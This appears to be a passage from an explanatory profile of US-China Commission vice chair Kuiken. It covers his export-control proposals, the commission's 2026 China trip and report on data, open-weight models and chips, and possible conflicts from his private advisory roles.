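He also complained that decisions on export controls "languish" with mid-level officials in several departments. He argued that if one senior person were responsible for all these decisions, disputes would reach the top faster and fewer would have to go through the National Security Council. Another of Miller's reasons was that the commerce secretary's job includes promoting American business abroad, which gives the department an incentive to go easy on controls that cost companies sales.

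Schneider doubted that a merger would fix this. He said senior officials under President Biden had disagreed about how hard to use the tools they controlled, and moving the offices would not make them agree. Other parts of the government would still want to promote exports, keep oil prices down or protect the financial system, wherever the new body was placed. He also asked what better intelligence would achieve if the administration had in effect paused new export controls for a year.

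Kuiken's answer addresses delay better than disagreement. A single agency would help when everyone agrees that a Chinese company is evading the rules but nobody senior has taken up the case. If the Treasury secretary thinks a sanction would damage the markets, the president still has to choose between advisers. The commission wanted the new body to be "unencumbered by the interagency processes", which would give other departments fewer chances to object. That would make tough controls more likely, so creating the body is a decision about policy as well as organization. Miller came close to conceding Schneider's point when he said that none of this could succeed without a national strategy for economic security. Miller also answered the question about the pause, saying that supporters of export controls had to make a better case for them. When Schneider later doubted that any of the recommendations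 would be carried out, Kuiken replied that he had always seen it as his job to keep pushing.

The commission did not say which department should house the new body. Kuiken noted that several committees share authority over the subject, led by the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House, so a merger would set off a fight in Congress too. The commission expected the change to take years and suggested quicker steps in the meantime. It wanted the Commerce bureau to require tracking technology for export-controlled AI chips and to pay whistleblowers. It also proposed letting Chinese customers rent some advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them, so that American suppliers could see who was using the chips and cut off access.

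### The 2026 visit and report

Kuiken and Schriver led a delegation to China on July 18, 2026, two months after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. It was the commission's first visit since 2019. In USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), Kuiken said that too much of Washington's debate relied on assumptions "a few years out of date" and that he wanted to replace some of them with firsthand facts.

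The group met Chinese officials, think tanks and companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. It did not get many of the meetings it had asked for, including some with leading technology companies. Kuiken called that "itself a data point" in USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), but did not say what it showed. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, offered an explanation quoted in 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile article from a Shanghai news site known in English as Guancha. He said Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy because it keeps recommending closer scrutiny of Chinese technology, so letting executives speak frankly to its members would be risky for China and bring little benefit. If Simon is right, the refusals reflect the commission's reputation more than anything about the companies. They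 also left Kuiken with less firsthand knowledge of the field he most wanted to understand. Kuiken said the commission would try to return at least once a year.

In a report on China's use of data published in August, the commission argued that American AI companies had used up most of the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data that web crawlers can't reach, from factories, vehicles and businesses. Kuiken told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, including a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset.

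The full report followed on November 18. The technology chapters listed in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover data and China's effort to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission made 30 recommendations and marked ten as most important. It proposed an "American data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data, similar to what Kuiken had described in August. It also wanted to stop data brokers from sending Americans' sensitive information to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even if those Americans consented. These are the whole commission's positions, and no public record shows which ones Kuiken proposed.

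The main AI recommendation was about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A commission analyst had explained their appeal in March in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026): Chinese labs charge much less than their competitors, and wide use of their models helps them improve, which attracts more users. Developers had by then built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The commission wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits for models used in critical infrastructure, in national security or with sensitive personal data, and clearer disclosure of where a model comes from. It did not propose a general ban.

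Two days later, the Republican chairs of two House committees published their own warning about American companies that use these models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that if the models became established, the chairs expected removing them to take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs relied on their own hearings and briefings, so the timing is not evidence that the commission influenced them.

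The commission wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The rule would cover advanced wafers, the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, and the packaging that joins the parts together. The 2025 rental plan, by contrast, would have let American suppliers monitor what Chinese customers did with the chips. Under the certification rule, an exporter could still sell China the chips to train a powerful model, as long as no American buyer went short and no other rule prevented the sale.

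## What does he do outside government, and what does he argue in his own name?

Since leaving the Senate in May 2024, Kuiken has advised companies and investors, held a fellowship at Stanford and joined several boards and advisory bodies. Some of these organizations have a stake in what the US-China Commission recommends. In talks and interviews he speaks most about chips and biotechnology, and he thinks Washington has been slow to see what it could lose in both industries.

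### His posts

| Organization | What it is | Kuiken's role | Earliest dated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover Institution | Public-policy research center at Stanford University | Distinguished Visiting Fellow | 2025 |
| Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) | Nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt that studies technology competition with China | Adviser | 2025 |
| Anthropic | AI company that develops the Claude models | Member of its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | January 2026 |
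| Silver Valley Strategies | Advisory firm | Managing member | 2026 |
| National Defense Industrial Association | Association of defense companies and people who work in the field | Board member | 2026 |
| Planetary Science Institute | Nonprofit research institute in Arizona that depends largely on NASA grants | Board member | 2026 |

He may have started any of these roles earlier. The first two dates come from a speaker biography that the US Chamber of Commerce published in 2025. The Anthropic post appears in the Hoover Institution's *Insights from the 2025 US-China Economic and Security Review Commission Report* (2026), a page for an event on January 29, 2026. Anthropic announced the council only in August 2025, so he had not held the post for long. The other three roles come from a biography on Hoover's website, written after he became the commission's vice chair. The Truman Center, a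 national-security organization in Washington, also lists him on its team, without a title.

A "managing member" runs a limited liability company and usually owns part of it. At Silver Valley Strategies, Kuiken advises founders, chief executives and investors on geopolitics and dealing with governments. The biography from January 2026 describes similar consulting for investment, AI, defense and technology firms but does not name the company. He may have set it up later that year, or the biography may have left it out.

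Anthropic's council of former senators and national-security officials advises the company on government uses of AI. SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. Kuiken probably knew Schmidt from the Senate, since Schmidt had advised Schumer and attended one of the AI forums.

Kuiken's work at Hoover overlaps with his work on the commission. At the January event, he and Schriver discussed the commission's 2025 report with two Hoover scholars, Erin Baggott Carter and Drew Endy. The moderator, Glenn Tiffert, leads Stanford's part in a $67 million research-security program that the CHIPS and Science Act authorized. Schriver joked at the University of Texas that Kuiken "just keeps pestering me to travel" to such events. Kuiken said that universities, businesses and research centers outside Washington had many good ideas and that the commission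 should go to them.

According to his biographies, he has written for the Financial Times, Newsweek and the Boston Globe; the Truman Center's version also lists Foreign Affairs. He explains his views at length in the Texas talk and his ChinaTalk interview.

### Taiwan's chips

In the talk, published by the Texas National Security Review, Kuiken told his audience that the camera and the wall timer in the room contained older types of chip, most of which came from Taiwan, as did the more advanced chips in their phones and the ones that ran Claude and ChatGPT. He called Taiwan "the island at the center of the world", borrowing the title of Russell Shorto's book about colonial Manhattan, and asked where the United States would get its chips if China moved against the island. Xi Jinping has told the Chinese military to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027. Kuiken said that date was very close,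 whether it was a deadline for being ready or for attacking.

The argument is strongest for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Kuiken did not mention that TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, with a $6.6 billion grant under the law he worked on for Schumer. Those plants reduce the risk but are far too small to replace the factories in Taiwan.

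His argument was weaker for the camera and the timer, because China also makes many of the world's older chips. In the ChinaTalk interview, his fellow commissioner Leland Miller listed these chips among the products Beijing could use to pressure the American economy. A war could cut the United States off from Taiwan's factories, but China could also withhold older chips without a war.

Kuiken also warned about Chinese hackers in American telecommunications networks. He called two campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, "operational preparation of the environment", a military term for work done before an operation. That description fits Volt Typhoon, which US agencies say broke into communications, energy, transport and water systems so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. The agencies have described Salt Typhoon, which got into phone companies' networks, mainly as spying.

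### Nvidia and export controls

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists two appearances by Kuiken on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, one of them titled "Why the Nvidia scandal is bigger than you think". By late 2026 the company was at the center of the dispute over selling chips to China. An alleged Chinese intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. On December 3 Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, where senators asked how many of Nvidia's advanced chips may have been diverted to China, and how (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

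Kuiken has complained that the intelligence agencies do too little for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. This matters for smuggling because smugglers can send chips through resellers the bureau has never heard of and so would not know to ask about. He also wanted Congress to give the bureau more money. "None of these things run on fairy dust," he told ChinaTalk.

Part of Kuiken's thinking goes back to the Iraq war. Early in his time on the Armed Services Committee, he worked on the Joint IED Defeat Organization, which the Pentagon set up to counter roadside bombs. When American forces found a way to detect or jam one type of bomb, the bomb makers changed the design. Kuiken calls this a "measure-countermeasure cycle" and expects the same in the economic contest with China. He also expects China to learn from the war in Iran, where he says the Pentagon's use of advanced language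 models greatly sped up operations. If he is right about the cycle, smugglers will find a way around any fixed rule on chips, so permanent staff and good intelligence would be more useful than a single sweeping ban.

Castro (2026), writing for the think tank ITIF in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, recommends targeted enforcement rather than a sweeping response to the Nvidia affair. He does not name Kuiken. He thinks the episode could hurt the United States far more than China. Investors had already lost hundreds of billions of dollars, and broad new restrictions could further weaken American chip companies and benefit their Chinese competitors.

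Kuiken could accept much of this, because targeted enforcement needs the intelligence and staff that he says the bureau lacks. Castro's objection is stronger against the certification rule the commission proposed in 2026, which would apply to honest chip exporters as well as smugglers. How much the rule would help Chinese competitors depends on how many comparable chips they can make.

### The infrastructure beneath biotechnology

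Kuiken argues that when China built up its drug industry under Made in China 2025, it also "created an infrastructure layer" that it can use across biotechnology, including for chemicals and materials. He says China built this capacity through its own investment. His most speculative example of a use was growing semiconductors, which he said a University of Washington professor was working on.

As evidence, he cited the commission's February 2025 hearing on the plan, where a Hoover colleague "sharpened all of our minds" about the urgency. The colleague was almost certainly Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who leads Hoover's work on biotechnology strategy. Endy's written testimony appears in *Strange Competition* (Endy 2025).

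Kuiken's argument is weakest where it moves from drugs to everything else. Drug plants make small amounts of very expensive products, while making bulk chemicals with living cells requires huge tanks and very low costs. American companies have struggled to get costs down. Amyris, a California company that made chemicals with engineered yeast, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Kuiken would have a better argument if he started from China's fermentation industry, which already makes a large share of the world's vitamins and amino acids cheaply.

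Groenewegen-Lau (2025), in *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems*, told the commission that Chinese and Western drug companies need each other, which complicates the picture of a contest between two separate industries. Western companies need new drugs because they face the loss of patents worth $250 billion. Many Chinese companies are short of venture capital and need cash and partners for the later stages of development. He reported a record $41.5 billion in licensing deals from China to the West. The deals benefit Western patients and drug companies, but they are also a sign of how many promising drugs now start in China, which supports Kuiken's view of China's progress.

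WuXi, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for other drug makers, is a good example of the infrastructure Kuiken means. It earned about 64% of its revenue in the United States in 2025, despite pressure from Washington since 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Its partners include Eli Lilly. WuXi has tried to distance itself from the Chinese gene-sequencing company BGI, arguing that as a foreign-invested company it is not allowed to do genomic sequencing in China. It has also sued the US Defense Department. WuXi's reliance on American customers gives Washington leverage over it, but a sudden break would also disrupt American drug makers.

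The government does not know how much the United States depends on China for drugs. Miller told ChinaTalk that many medicines imported from India are made from Chinese materials. Even after months of research with access to government data, the commission could give only a range for the share, because no law had required the Food and Drug Administration to collect the figures. Collecting them would be a cheap first step and would help show which ingredients need a second supplier.

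### Who makes China policy

Kuiken also argues that Congress has driven many of the biggest changes in China policy over the past decade. He cites sanctions laws, the CHIPS and Science Act and a 2018 law that strengthened government reviews of foreign investment. He says Congress also used the National Defense Authorization Act to update US policy on Taiwan over the administration's objections.

Schneider replied on ChinaTalk that presidents do not always carry out what Congress passes. Both Joe Biden and Donald Trump had put off enforcing the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Kuiken compared the relationship between the two branches to a fishbowl that someone keeps tilting, so that the water never settles. When a president ignores Congress, he said, it can respond with new restrictions or by withholding funds.

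His examples are real, but he leaves out some of the largest changes. Trump imposed tariffs on China in 2018, and the Biden administration introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Both used powers Congress had already granted, so neither needed a new law. Congress has more control over whether a policy lasts. In the same interview, Miller said that limits on American investment in China would not be durable until Congress wrote them into law.

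### Public office and private work

Kuiken advises AI and defense firms while serving on a commission whose recommendations could affect their business. The commission's website lists his private roles next to his public one. Outside work is common among commissioners. Miller has his research firm, and Schriver is a partner in the consulting firm Pacific Solutions.

AI companies would have received contracts under the 2024 proposal for an AGI program. Kuiken promoted it before Anthropic's council existed, so he cannot have been a member at the time. His biographies do not give a start date for his consulting, so he may already have had other AI clients.

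The overlap is clearer in the 2026 report, which came out while he was vice chair and a member of the council. The commission recommended limits on Chinese open-weight models, and those limits could bring customers to competing American developers, including Anthropic. The limits also have a security rationale, and no public record shows that Kuiken proposed them.

The commission works by consensus, which limits what any one member can do for a client but also gives each member some power to hold up a recommendation. Schriver joked in Texas about Kuiken threatening consensus at the end of the year. Kuiken said he would never do that, though he would like to write a dissent one day.

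His biographies do not list Silver Valley's clients, so readers cannot compare them with the commission's recommendations. The biographies also do not mention whether he steps aside when a subject affects a client.

Kuiken told the Texas audience that think tanks' incentives were "a little skewed" and spoke of a "think tank industrial complex". He said the commission could inform people without such complicated incentives. He did not explain why he thought the incentives were skewed, but the usual complaint is that think tanks depend on donors with an interest in their findings. A commissioner with private clients can face a similar pressure. The commission's staff provides some protection by checking members' ideas against the evidence and, according to Miller, often telling them that the evidence is not there.
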